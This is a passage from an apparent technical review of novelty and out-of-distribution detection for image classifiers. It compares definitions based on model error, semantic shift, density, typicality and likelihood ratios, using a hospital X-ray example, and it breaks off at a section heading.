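Guérin and colleagues argue that safety monitors should have focused on the model's performance from the start. Let f(x) be the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. The model's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), and a perfect monitor accepts every input inside the scope and rejects every input outside it. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. It doesn't require anyone to decide where the training distribution ends, and a tester with labelled data can find the errors by running the model. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, adopts the same target.

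Detecting novel inputs is different from detecting inputs that a model will get wrong. A model can give the right answer on an input unlike its training data, and rejecting that input makes the system less available. It can also give the wrong answer on an input that resembles its training data, and accepting that input is dangerous.

To find out how often this happens, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the test labels to identify novel images. They tested it on 27 combinations of familiar and novel images, with two networks each. The novel images belonged to new categories in a third of the combinations, were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images in another third, and were adversarial attacks (images altered to make a model fail) in the rest. With new categories, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments.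 With the other two kinds of novelty, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The figure of 7% depends on how many novel inputs the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 94% of familiar inputs right and all novel ones wrong. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, it makes 1,060 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 1,000, or 94%. But if only 100 inputs in 10,000 are novel, the classifier makes 594 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on novel ones, and the same detector catches only 14%. At a hospital where new diseases are rare, even a perfect novelty detector would miss most wrong diagnoses.

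Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reach a similar position by starting from the purpose that researchers themselves state. Researchers often introduce their work on novelty detection by saying that classifiers fail silently and that they aim to catch these failures. They then evaluate their methods against an "outlier" label that is assigned regardless of whether the classifier was right.

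Jaeger and colleagues propose grading confidence scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve. A tester ranks the inputs by confidence, accepts the top one, then the top two, and so on, and averages the error rates among the accepted inputs. Suppose a classifier gets three of four scans right. If the wrong one ranks third, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.146. If it ranks last, the average is 0.063. If the classifier makes no errors, the average is 0, whatever the ranking.

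The measure therefore rewards preventing errors as well as detecting them. Some methods alter the classifier, and a method that makes it worse may get a higher AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues found a case where AUROC was misleading. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate confidence, separated right answers from wrong ones better than a simpler method did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the simpler method, which averages predictions over many runs with random parts of the network switched off, also made the classifier more accurate, and it scored better on the combined measure for both datasets.

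They then compared methods from several research fields on new categories, image corruptions and unfamiliar subgroups of known classes, using animal photographs and medical images among others. None of the published methods they tested beat the softmax baseline across this range. The baseline is the probability that the classifier assigns to its top-ranked label. Methods from the novelty literature did best only when the new categories were very different from the old ones, as with house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

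### Is an error on a familiar input novel?

One objection to defining novelty by error is that it can count familiar inputs as novel. Suppose two lung conditions often cast the same shadow on a scan, and the hospital's training set contains thousands of examples of each. The classifier will still get some of them wrong, and training on more scans will not help. Those errors are worth catching, but nobody would ordinarily call the scans novel.

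Guérin and colleagues reply that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions, and that novelty was only ever a proxy for error. They also argue that an input the model gets wrong is probably unfamiliar to it, whatever the input's origin, because the model's internal representation of it is unlikely to resemble those of other inputs in its class. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. In a two-dimensional map of the network's internal features, the correctly classified images formed compact clusters and the misclassified ones lay scattered outside them.

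Such maps can distort distances, so Guérin and colleagues also ran an experiment with a simple monitor that draws a box around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside it. When they drew the box without the misclassified images, the monitor caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and about 68% of its rejections were justified in both cases. The improvement is statistically clear but small, so misclassified training images account for only a little of what the monitor misses.

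Jaeger and colleagues concede more to the objection. They propose leaving misclassified familiar inputs out of the test when the question is how well a method finds new categories. Counting these inputs as failures would make the result harder to interpret, while the usual protocol gives a method credit for accepting them. Leaving them out seems right, since a list of ambiguous pneumonias would not help a hospital discover new diseases. If the hospital wants to prevent wrong diagnoses instead, it should measure errors and stop using the word "novel".

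Model error is an odd definition of novelty for two other reasons. It depends on the model, so retraining the classifier can change whether the same scan counts as novel. It also includes errors that no system could avoid, which regret excludes.

The hospital's four inputs come out as follows.

| Input | New category | Any change of source | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, ordinary pneumonia | no | yes | only if the classifier gets it wrong |
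| Disease absent from training | yes | yes, if the disease is new to the hospital's patients | yes |
| Photograph of a cat | yes | yes | yes |
| Rare condition | no | no | only if the classifier gets it wrong |

Only the cat counts as novel under all three targets. The unknown disease is a new category for the classifier, but its source may be the same as before, because the disease may have been present among the patients all along and the hospital may not have scanned anyone who had it when it collected the training data. The rare condition counts only under model error, and an error is quite likely with three training examples.

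Each target also calls for a different response. A new category needs a specialist to identify the disease and perhaps add a label. A change of source may need an engineer to check the scanner, and a probable error needs a radiologist to read the scan.

### What existing detectors pick up

A test for new categories needs novel images that differ from the training images in category and in as little else as possible. Otherwise a detector can succeed by using differences in camera or website. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD for this purpose. Its familiar images come from ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its novel images come from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn, so both sets were gathered in the same way.

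Most of the work was removing doubtful classes. Yang and colleagues excluded any class that contains a familiar one or falls within it, such as "frozen dessert", which contains the familiar class "ice cream". They excluded all living things because the label hierarchy is inconsistent for them and does not place "cattle" under "herbivore". They also excluded classes that a broader reading of the familiar labels would cover, as in the cat example. They then spent 20 hours inspecting the remaining classes by eye to remove pairs like violin and viola, and another six hours checking for mislabelled images. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

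The ImageNet-OOD study tested nine detectors on 13 networks. On an earlier set of new-category images from a different source, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.901, against 0.846 for the softmax baseline. On the ImageNet-OOD images, the same detector scored 0.795 and the baseline 0.798, and no detector beat the baseline by as much as one percentage point. Much of the earlier advantage therefore appears to have come from differences other than category.

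Another comparison treated ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, as familiar and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of unfamiliar classes, as novel. A detector of new categories should give the ImageNet-OOD images higher novelty scores. All nine detectors had AUROCs below 0.5, so they more often gave the higher score to the ImageNet-R images. The baseline was near chance at 0.48, while ViM, a more recent method that combines the network's features and outputs, had 0.36.

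For example, the classifier recognised an ostrich in one photograph with almost complete confidence, and three recent detectors rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still right, with 98% confidence, but two of the detectors now rated the photograph as more familiar than only about 61% of those images.

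Detectors can respond to an image's appearance even when the network is untrained. Yang and colleagues ran several detectors on networks with random parameters, for which no image should be more novel than any other. But the detectors rated blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD, they stayed close to the expected AUROC of 0.5.

The experiments also show how errors on familiar inputs can distort a comparison. Max-Logit, a detector that uses the classifier's highest raw output before its conversion to a probability, had an AUROC of 0.805 for detecting new categories, slightly above the baseline's 0.798. But when the target was model error, the baseline scored higher, at 0.869 to Max-Logit's 0.841. Both tests used the same images of new categories, and the two methods ranked those images almost identically. Max-Logit did better on new categories because it rated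 misclassified familiar images as more familiar than the baseline did. This is an improvement if the target is new categories, but a safety monitor should rate those images as less familiar.

The choice of target matters for text too. Arora and colleagues found that language models were better at detecting changes of background and classifiers were better at detecting changes of meaning. A hypothetical example suggests why. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell favourable from hostile film reviews in a newspaper, and a language model is trained on the same reviews. The classifier may label restaurant reviews confidently and correctly, since "awful" means the same in both, while the language model would assign low probability to words about food. If the newspaper then prints an article on a topic absent from the classifier's labels, the article's style may be typical of the language model's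 training data, but none of the classifier's labels will fit.

In later work, Long and colleagues partly disagree with Yang and colleagues about images. They tested eight detectors on images sorted by degree of shift and concluded that most respond mainly to semantic shift and are not much affected by covariate shift. But Yang and colleagues changed the appearance of known classes and found that detectors flagged them, whereas Long and colleagues changed the appearance of images already in the novel pool. Their main results therefore do not show how often a detector would wrongly flag a known class in a new style.

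Their range of styles was also narrow at first, because ImageNet-21K contains much the same kinds of picture as ImageNet-1K. When they generated images in 51 more varied styles, such as stained glass and paper cut-outs, many detectors gave higher novelty scores to styles further from the training photographs. The results suggest that appearance matters a good deal to current detectors once it changes enough.

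### Is there a boundary at all?

Long and colleagues built their test because they doubt that anyone can draw the line between familiar and novel categories. In their examples, a benchmark might treat "African elephant" as familiar and "African bush elephant" as novel, and a picture with the new label "athlete" may also show a T-shirt, which is a familiar class. Deciding which classes to leave out of ImageNet-OOD took days of judgement.

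Long and colleagues compare the problem to the sorites paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that one could keep removing grains without ever reaching a point where the heap is gone. Likewise, a series of images could run from a familiar elephant to a gasket in steps too small to matter, and no particular step would seem to make the image novel. They conclude that researchers should measure how much an image has changed instead of arguing over whether it is novel.

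The measure developed by Long and colleagues uses CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and captions similar lists of numbers. They learned a transformation that rearranges each list so that the first half represents meaning and the second half appearance. They trained it on text, because text is easy to edit. In a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", one can change the animal and keep the style, or change the style and keep the animal. The training pushes the first half to differ when the animal changes and the second half to differ when the style changes. Since CLIP represents images and text in a common space, the transformation can also be applied to images.

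The semantic shift of a test image x is its distance from the nearest training image, using only the semantic half:

D_sem(x) = min dist(x_sem, t_sem), where the minimum runs over all training images t

D_cov has the same form but uses the other half. Both measure the smallest dissimilarity, as in Boult and colleagues' definition, but without a threshold. In practice, Long and colleagues measured dissimilarity to the tenth-nearest training image instead of the nearest, so that one unusual image could not distort the result.

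The training image closest in meaning to a new image is not always the closest in appearance. If the training set contains photographs of elephants and cartoons of dogs, a cartoon elephant can score low on both measures, even though no training image is a cartoon of an elephant. A tester who cares about new combinations would need a third measure.

Long and colleagues divided each scale into eight levels and sorted about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into the resulting 64 cells. The cell with the smallest shift on both scales holds 472,201 images, while the cell with the smallest semantic shift and the largest covariate shift is empty. They left out cells that had too few images for a fair test.

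Long and colleagues then treated each remaining cell in turn as the novel pool, with ImageNet-1K's test images as the familiar one. The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. This appears to mean percentage points, since the softmax baseline gained 5.59 points per level, or about 39 over seven steps. GradNorm and RankFeat improved much less. The researchers suspect that these two detectors rely on low-level features that CLIP does not extract.

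The result depends on using CLIP to measure meaning. As a check, Long and colleagues classified ImageNet-1K photographs using each half of CLIP's numbers separately. Classification was correct 67% of the time with the semantic half, compared with 70% with all the numbers. With the appearance half, it was correct 7% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The appearance half therefore still contains some information about meaning, so the two axes of the grid are not fully separate.

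### Does a graded score do away with the threshold?

A graded score removes much of the need for a threshold when comparing detectors. A researcher can plot performance against the degree of shift, and readers can look at the part of the curve that concerns them.

The calculation still depends on the old yes-or-no label, though. Calculating an AUROC requires a pool of novel images, so Long and colleagues had to count every image in the lowest cells as novel, including those whose meaning hardly differs from the training images. A low AUROC in those cells does not show that a detector is poor, since it may be reasonable to treat an African bush elephant as familiar. Part of the gain of nearly 40% may occur because the label "novel" becomes more appropriate as the shift grows.

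Anyone who has to act on the graded score still needs a threshold. The hospital must either send a scan to a radiologist or not, and a semantic shift of 0.3 does not determine which. The sorites paradox shows that no threshold is uniquely correct, but the hospital can still choose one. Doctors use 38 °C as the threshold for fever, although that value isn't uniquely correct either.

The hospital can at least tie the threshold to something it cares about, the model's accuracy. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of images out-of-distribution when accuracy on the set falls below a level the user has chosen. With a minimum of 75%, the images at brightness factor 2 would pass and those at factor 3 would not. This definition applies to sets, not single images, and someone still has to choose the minimum, but people can argue more usefully about an acceptable error rate than about a distance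 between lists of numbers.

Defining novelty by model error avoids most of the paradox, because an answer is usually either right or wrong. The definition is vague only where the correct answer is in doubt. Guérin and colleagues show a dog photograph so overexposed that "dog" may no longer be the right label.

### Training for one target at the expense of another

Developers who have chosen new categories as their target sometimes train the model for it directly. In outlier exposure, the model learns from labelled examples as usual, but it also receives a collection of outliers and learns to spread its probability evenly over the known labels whenever it meets one. It minimises the sum

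average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar examples + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model's probabilities match the desired ones, u gives every label the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers matter. With ten labels, the cross-entropy for an outlier is 2.30 if the model gives every label the same probability. It rises to about 4.15 if the model gives 91% to one label and 1% to each of the others, so the model learns not to make confident predictions on outliers.

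Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most of the new categories they tried, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. But on familiar categories with a changed appearance, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than the ordinary network's. It was also less accurate on unaltered familiar images.

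The second network must have chosen the wrong label more often. Lower confidence alone would not have reduced its accuracy, because an answer counts as correct if the right label has the highest probability, however low. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the model to be unsure about a large and varied set of inputs. Their comparison used one small network design and one collection of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ in other models.

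A different limitation of using an extra label for outliers is that the classifier may learn only a few particular kinds of novelty from its examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

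If the hospital trained its classifier on outliers, the classifier might catch more unknown diseases but also misread more of the ordinary pneumonias from the new scanner. The hospital would need to test it on both kinds of case before using it.

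## Measuring novelty by low probability

Once the hospital has decided which differences count, it needs a way to measure them. One option is to call an input novel if the familiar source would rarely produce anything like it. The engineer fits a probability model p to the training inputs, ignoring their labels, and gives each new input x the novelty score −log p(x). An input might count as novel if it scores higher than 95% of held-out familiar inputs. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using probability density this way to check neural networks.

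For continuous inputs such as brightness, p(x) is a density, which becomes a probability only when multiplied by a volume. A point can therefore have a very high density and still lie in a region so small that the source almost never produces anything there.

The score is used because a classifier has probably learned little about regions where training examples are sparse. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) found some support for this in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*. They fitted a probability model to the features a classifier extracts from its inputs, and the classifier's errors tended to occur where that model assigned low probability. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) also describes an early success, in which a model trained on four classes detected data from a fifth. But each input in that experiment had only 16 numbers, while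 even a tiny colour photograph has thousands.

### House numbers and everyday photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried the method on images. They trained Glow, a generative model whose density can be computed exactly, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST's small pictures of clothing and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST.

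The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Training data | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
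| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

In both cases the novel images had the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. The density at an average house number was therefore about 2^3,300 times the density at an average test photograph. A cutoff that accepts the photographs will also accept the house numbers.

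Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), gave the same ordering as Glow, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. The effect depended on which data set the model was trained on, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave everyday photographs a lower density. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

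Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have roughly the same averages but vary less around them. For a restricted version of Glow, they used an approximation to show that a less varied data set with the same averages should get a higher density whatever parameters the model has learned. If this explanation is right, greying an image by moving its pixel values towards the middle of the scale should also raise its density. When they did this, the density of both photographs and house numbers went up.

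Zhang and Wischik show that the same thing happens with a single variable and a perfect model. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel values follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The familiar density is highest at 0, where the novel values cluster. A novel value scores as more novel than a familiar one only if it lies further from 0. This happens in about 6% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.06.

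They conclude that people had confused detecting outliers with detecting inputs from a different source. Low density is a reasonable test for an outlier, but an input from a different source need not be an outlier. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.94 in this example, but a value of 10 would then count as thoroughly familiar. It seems better to flag densities that are either unusually high or unusually low, and there is a geometrical reason to do so.

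### Why samples avoid the point of highest density

Take 1,000 independent measurements, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and treat them as one point x in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The log density of this standard Gaussian is

log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared measurements, and ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The log density is highest at the origin, where ‖x‖² is 0. For an ordinary sample, ‖x‖² is about 1,000, since each squared measurement averages 1. The origin's log density therefore exceeds an ordinary sample's by about 500, which makes its density e^500 times higher.

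Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. Their distance from it is about √1,000, or 31.6, and about 95% of them lie between 30.2 and 33.0. This is because in 1,000 dimensions, the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r^999. At half the usual radius, the density is about 10^163 times higher, but a shell of the same thickness has about 10^301 times less volume, so a sample is about 10^138 times less likely to fall there.

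The typical set is the region where samples do fall. More exactly, it contains the points whose −log p(x) is within some small margin ε of its average, which is called the entropy. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian this condition reduces to

|1,000 − ‖x‖²| / 2 ≤ ε

With ε at about 44, the typical set is the shell between radii 30.2 and 33.0 and contains about 95% of samples. The origin's value differs from the average by 500, so the origin lies far outside the set.

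*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that image models behave in the same way. Its example is a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but every image drawn from the Gaussian looks like noise. Similarly, the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything resembling a house number, even though it gave house numbers such high density.

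### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of M inputs. The score is the absolute difference between the batch's average −log p(x) and the model's entropy. They estimated the entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training set, which worked better than averaging over samples from the model. They then scored many batches of size M drawn from held-out familiar data and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. A batch is novel if its score exceeds the threshold, whether its density is unusually low or high.

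With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches containing two images and all of those containing ten. It flagged about 1% of familiar batches at both sizes. Averaging over more images makes a small shift easier to see, as it did with the brightness of scans from two machines, but a hospital that must judge each scan separately can't do this.

The test also failed on some pairs of data sets. CIFAR-100 contains photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but has different labels, and the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. The test is unreliable when the novel source's typical set falls inside the familiar source's. After Glow had learned from photographs of faces, everyday photographs had almost the same distribution of log densities as new faces. Their average log density was closer to the entropy than that of the faces,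 so no threshold could reject them while accepting the faces.

Results for the same pair of data sets also varied with the model. The next table shows results for models trained on images of clothing and tested in batches of 25 on NotMNIST, a set of printed letters.

| Model | Novel batches flagged | Familiar batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | 100% | 1% |
| PixelCNN | 1% | 5% |
| VAE | 100% | 4% |

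The test reduces each input to one number, and an unusual input can still get an ordinary value. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a point with one measurement at 31.6 and all the others at 0 is at the usual distance from the origin. It passes the test, although one of its measurements is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean.

Li and colleagues object that distance from the origin is only one of many properties by which to judge typicality. Another is the average of the 1,000 measurements, which stays within about 0.06 of zero for ordinary samples. The origin is typical by this standard. A point with every measurement equal to 1 has the usual distance from the origin, but its average of 1 is far outside that range. The definition based on log density gives a reason to prefer distance, but log density depends on how the data are written down.

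### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider a probability model that is exactly right. They argue that whether an object counts as anomalous should not depend on the form in which the same information is recorded. A judgment based on density can change with that form, even for one-dimensional data.

Let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is less likely than any other. Now record Y = X² instead. Anyone who knows Y can recover X, so no information is lost. The probability that Y is at most y equals the probability that X is at most √y, which is √y. Differentiating gives the density of Y:

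p(y) = 1 / (2√y)

The density is 5 at y = 0.01, 1 at y = 0.25, and 0.5 at y = 1, so the value 1 is now the least likely. A rule that flags the 5% of data with the lowest density flags every case where X was above 0.95. If the engineer instead records the square root of X, the density is 2y, which is lowest near 0, and the same rule flags every case where X was below 0.05. The rule flags opposite ends of the same data in the two cases, even though both models of the data are perfect.

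The general formula for an invertible change of variable f is

density of f(x) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f crowds them together. With several variables, the factor by which f changes local volume (the Jacobian determinant) replaces |f′(x)|.

Le Lan and Dinh use the formula to prove three stronger results, under mild conditions. First, for any distribution, some change of coordinates makes it uniform, so every input has the same density and passes the typicality test. Second, a change of coordinates can rank the points by density in almost any chosen order. Third, with two or more variables, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so requiring the data to follow a standard Gaussian would not help.

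They illustrate the problem with an image made mostly of black pixels. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the black pixels' colour range has a thousand times the volume of the white range, so black and white pixels both have a density of about 0.001. Only the grey pixels have a lower density, at 0.0001.

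Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely distort their data on purpose. But cameras and image software apply transformations that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind, and the hospital's scanner might store either the intensity of the X-rays or its logarithm. The proofs show that low density doesn't guarantee novelty. They don't show that pixels are always a poor choice, or that the choice of coordinates caused the failure with house numbers. A user of the method has to justify the chosen representation, just as they would a dissimilarity function.

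### Comparing two densities

The likelihood ratio divides the novel source's density by the familiar source's density. This removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of variable divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

In the example above, suppose novel values of X have density 2x, so they tend to be larger than familiar ones. The ratio of novel to familiar density at x is 2x/1 = 2x. After squaring, the novel density becomes 2√y/(2√y) = 1 and the familiar density becomes 1/(2√y), so the ratio is 2√y = 2x, as before.

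Zhang and Wischik justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When both sources are known, no test with the same false alarm rate misses fewer novel inputs than a test based on the ratio, so the ratio gives the highest possible AUROC.

With only a stand-in for the novel source, that guarantee is lost. Zhang and Wischik show that many published detectors can be read as likelihood ratios with different stand-ins:

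- a constant, which treats novel inputs as spread evenly over the whole space;
- a model trained on a large, general collection of images;
- a model trained on altered copies of the familiar images, which keep the background but lose the subject;
- a model that considers only small patches of the image, and so captures texture but not overall content;
- a general-purpose compression program, which treats an image as more probable the fewer bits it needs.

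Dividing a constant by p(x) ranks inputs in the same order as −log p(x). Ranking inputs by low density is therefore equivalent to using a likelihood ratio in which the density of novel inputs is constant, which means assuming, without stating it, that novel inputs are evenly spread. This assumption makes the ranking depend on the choice of coordinates, because data that are evenly spread in X are not evenly spread in X².

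A stand-in such as the compression program can correct the result for house numbers. The log of the ratio is then the number of bits the familiar model uses for the image minus the number the program uses. On the averages above, the familiar model uses about 10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 7,300 for a house number. Suppose the program uses 14,000 bits for the photograph and 8,000 for the simpler house number (both figures are invented). The scores are then −3,400 for the photograph and −700 for the house number, so the house number correctly gets the higher score.

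But each stand-in is a guess about what novel inputs will be like. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods using altered copies of the familiar data fail on certain novel data sets. Zhang and Wischik suggest that collections of real images work better because they share more with the novel images in the tests. If so, a good result may partly reflect how well the researchers guessed what the test would contain. Researchers cannot avoid guessing altogether. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance at separating a known source from a completely unspecified one.

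### Can a better model detect worse?

A more accurate model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting novelty. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values have mean 0, novel values have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

Under the true familiar density, the novelty score increases with distance from 0, so the AUROC is the chance that a novel value N is further from 0 than a familiar value F. This happens when N − F and N + F have the same sign. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 2 and variance 2. Each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point. The AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079², or about 0.86.

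The likelihood ratio is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so its AUROC is the chance that N exceeds F, about 0.92. The familiar density does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score. A value of 2 is about seven times as likely under the novel source as under the familiar one, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar source.

Now suppose the engineer's model has the right standard deviation but places the familiar mean at μ instead of 0. The same calculation gives the following results.

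| Mean assumed by the model, μ | AUROC |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0.92 |
| 0 (correct) | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 |

The best detection comes from moving μ ever further below its true value, although the model then describes the familiar data arbitrarily badly. This isn't practical, because the engineer would need to know where the novel data lie. If the novel values had mean −2, the same error would ruin the detector.

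Experiments with images gave similar results. Li and colleagues modelled the features that a network computes for ImageNet photographs, using one Gaussian cluster per class. They then replaced the measured shape of the clusters, step by step, with a sphere. With each step, the model fitted the familiar data less well, but its AUROC for detecting the new categories in ImageNet-OOD rose. In another experiment, they trained models of various sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the worst fit detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, better-fitting models had lower AUROCs.

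They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent kind of image generator, for which they had to score images by an approximate log density. It detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model could often restore them accurately, although it had never trained on such images. A model that has learned general regularities of images can apply them to unfamiliar subjects, which is useful for generating pictures but not for detecting novelty.

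Low probability can be a poor measure of novelty partly because a full model of the data includes distinctions that the user doesn't care about. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model of breeds will rate an ordinary dog as far more novel than an ordinary cat, even if the user only wants to find other animals. Li and colleagues recommend modelling a coarser description that keeps the relevant distinctions and, ideally, nothing else. Choosing that description again requires deciding which distinctions are relevant.

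### Typicality for text

A language model assigns an actual probability to each sequence of symbols, usually reported as perplexity, which a later section covers. The change-of-variable argument does not apply directly, because discrete sequences have no volume to stretch. But Le Lan and Dinh note that the probabilities can still change with an arbitrary choice, such as how the text is divided into symbols.

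Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply typicality to prompts sent to chatbots. They model acceptable prompts and flag whatever departs from them, instead of listing known kinds of harmful prompt. They first converted 10,000 safe prompts into embeddings, lists of 1,024 numbers that represent meaning. The distances of these embeddings from their average closely followed the distribution expected of a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, so the safe prompts lay in a thin shell like the one described above.

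The shell alone was a mediocre detector. Distance from the average separated safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.733, which rose to 0.944 when the distance accounted for how the safe embeddings vary in different directions. Instead of either distance, the final system computes four statistics about a prompt's nearest neighbours in each of three embedding networks and models how those twelve numbers are distributed for safe prompts. The system measures typicality in a looser sense than the 2019 test, since the score doesn't come from the log density of the text.

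On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the system wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when its threshold caught 95% of the harmful texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the safe examples came from collections of instructions written for chatbots, so a detector could do well partly by telling instructions from tweets. Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless prompts that look harmful. This result is better evidence that the system responds to more than the source of the text.

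### The X-ray cases

Suppose the hospital fits a probability model to the pixels of its own scans. The novelty score of an image from the new scanner then depends on how the image differs from those scans. Extra grain adds variation that was not in the training scans, which lowers the density and raises the novelty score. Lower contrast brings the pixel values closer together and may raise the density, as greying did for photographs. A low-density test would then miss the images, but a typicality test might flag them.

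The unknown disease may alter only a small patch of the scan. If the rest of the scan is ordinary, the log density of the whole image will probably fall within the normal range, and both tests will miss the disease. The cat photograph is likely to have a low density because it has more detail than a chest X-ray, but a photograph of a blurred cat against a plain wall might have a high density.

Measuring novelty by low probability may miss the rare condition, even though it appears in only three scans in 100,000. Suppose that ordinary pneumonia appears in 30% of scans, that the model has learned these frequencies exactly, and that the scans are otherwise equally probable. The rare condition then lowers the log density by log(0.3/0.00003), or about 9, compared with pneumonia. But in the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the log density of ordinary samples already varies with a standard deviation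 of about 22. A full-sized scan has far more than 1,000 pixels, so irrelevant differences between patients could easily hide the effect of the rare condition. A model of the diagnoses alone would show the effect clearly, but the hospital would need to know the diagnosis before computing the score.

With a likelihood ratio, the hospital can choose what to look for. If it uses everyday photographs as the stand-in, the ratio should flag the cat but none of the three X-rays. If it uses scans from other makes of machine, the ratio should flag the scan from the new scanner, but the cat could get almost any score because it would be improbable under both models. To detect the unknown disease, the hospital would need to use scans of diseases missing from its training data as the stand-in, and it would have to hope that the next new disease resembles them.

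## Measuring novelty by distance from the training examples

The hospital can also compare each new scan directly with the scans it already has, and call the new scan novel if it is too far from them. This requires a representation (the list of numbers that stands for each scan), a way to measure the distance between two such lists, and a rule for combining many distances into one novelty score.

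Researchers usually measure distance in a feature space, the space of internal vectors that a trained network uses to represent its inputs. The vector often comes from the penultimate layer, the last one before the network computes a score for each label. Researchers could compare raw pixels instead, but the resulting distances are often misleading. If a patient stands two centimetres further to the left, many pixels in the scan change even though it shows the same lungs.

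The simplest rule uses the distance to the nearest training example. A stricter rule uses the distance to the k-th nearest, so that a few odd training examples can't make an input count as familiar. Another rule uses the distance to the closest class centre, which is the average of the training examples in a class.

These rules can disagree. Suppose a network reduces each scan to one number, and the healthy class contains front views near 0 and side views near 10. The class centre is at 5, where there are no training scans. A new scan at 5 gets the lowest possible novelty score from the class-centre rule, although the nearest training scan is about 5 units away.

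### Nearest neighbours in feature space

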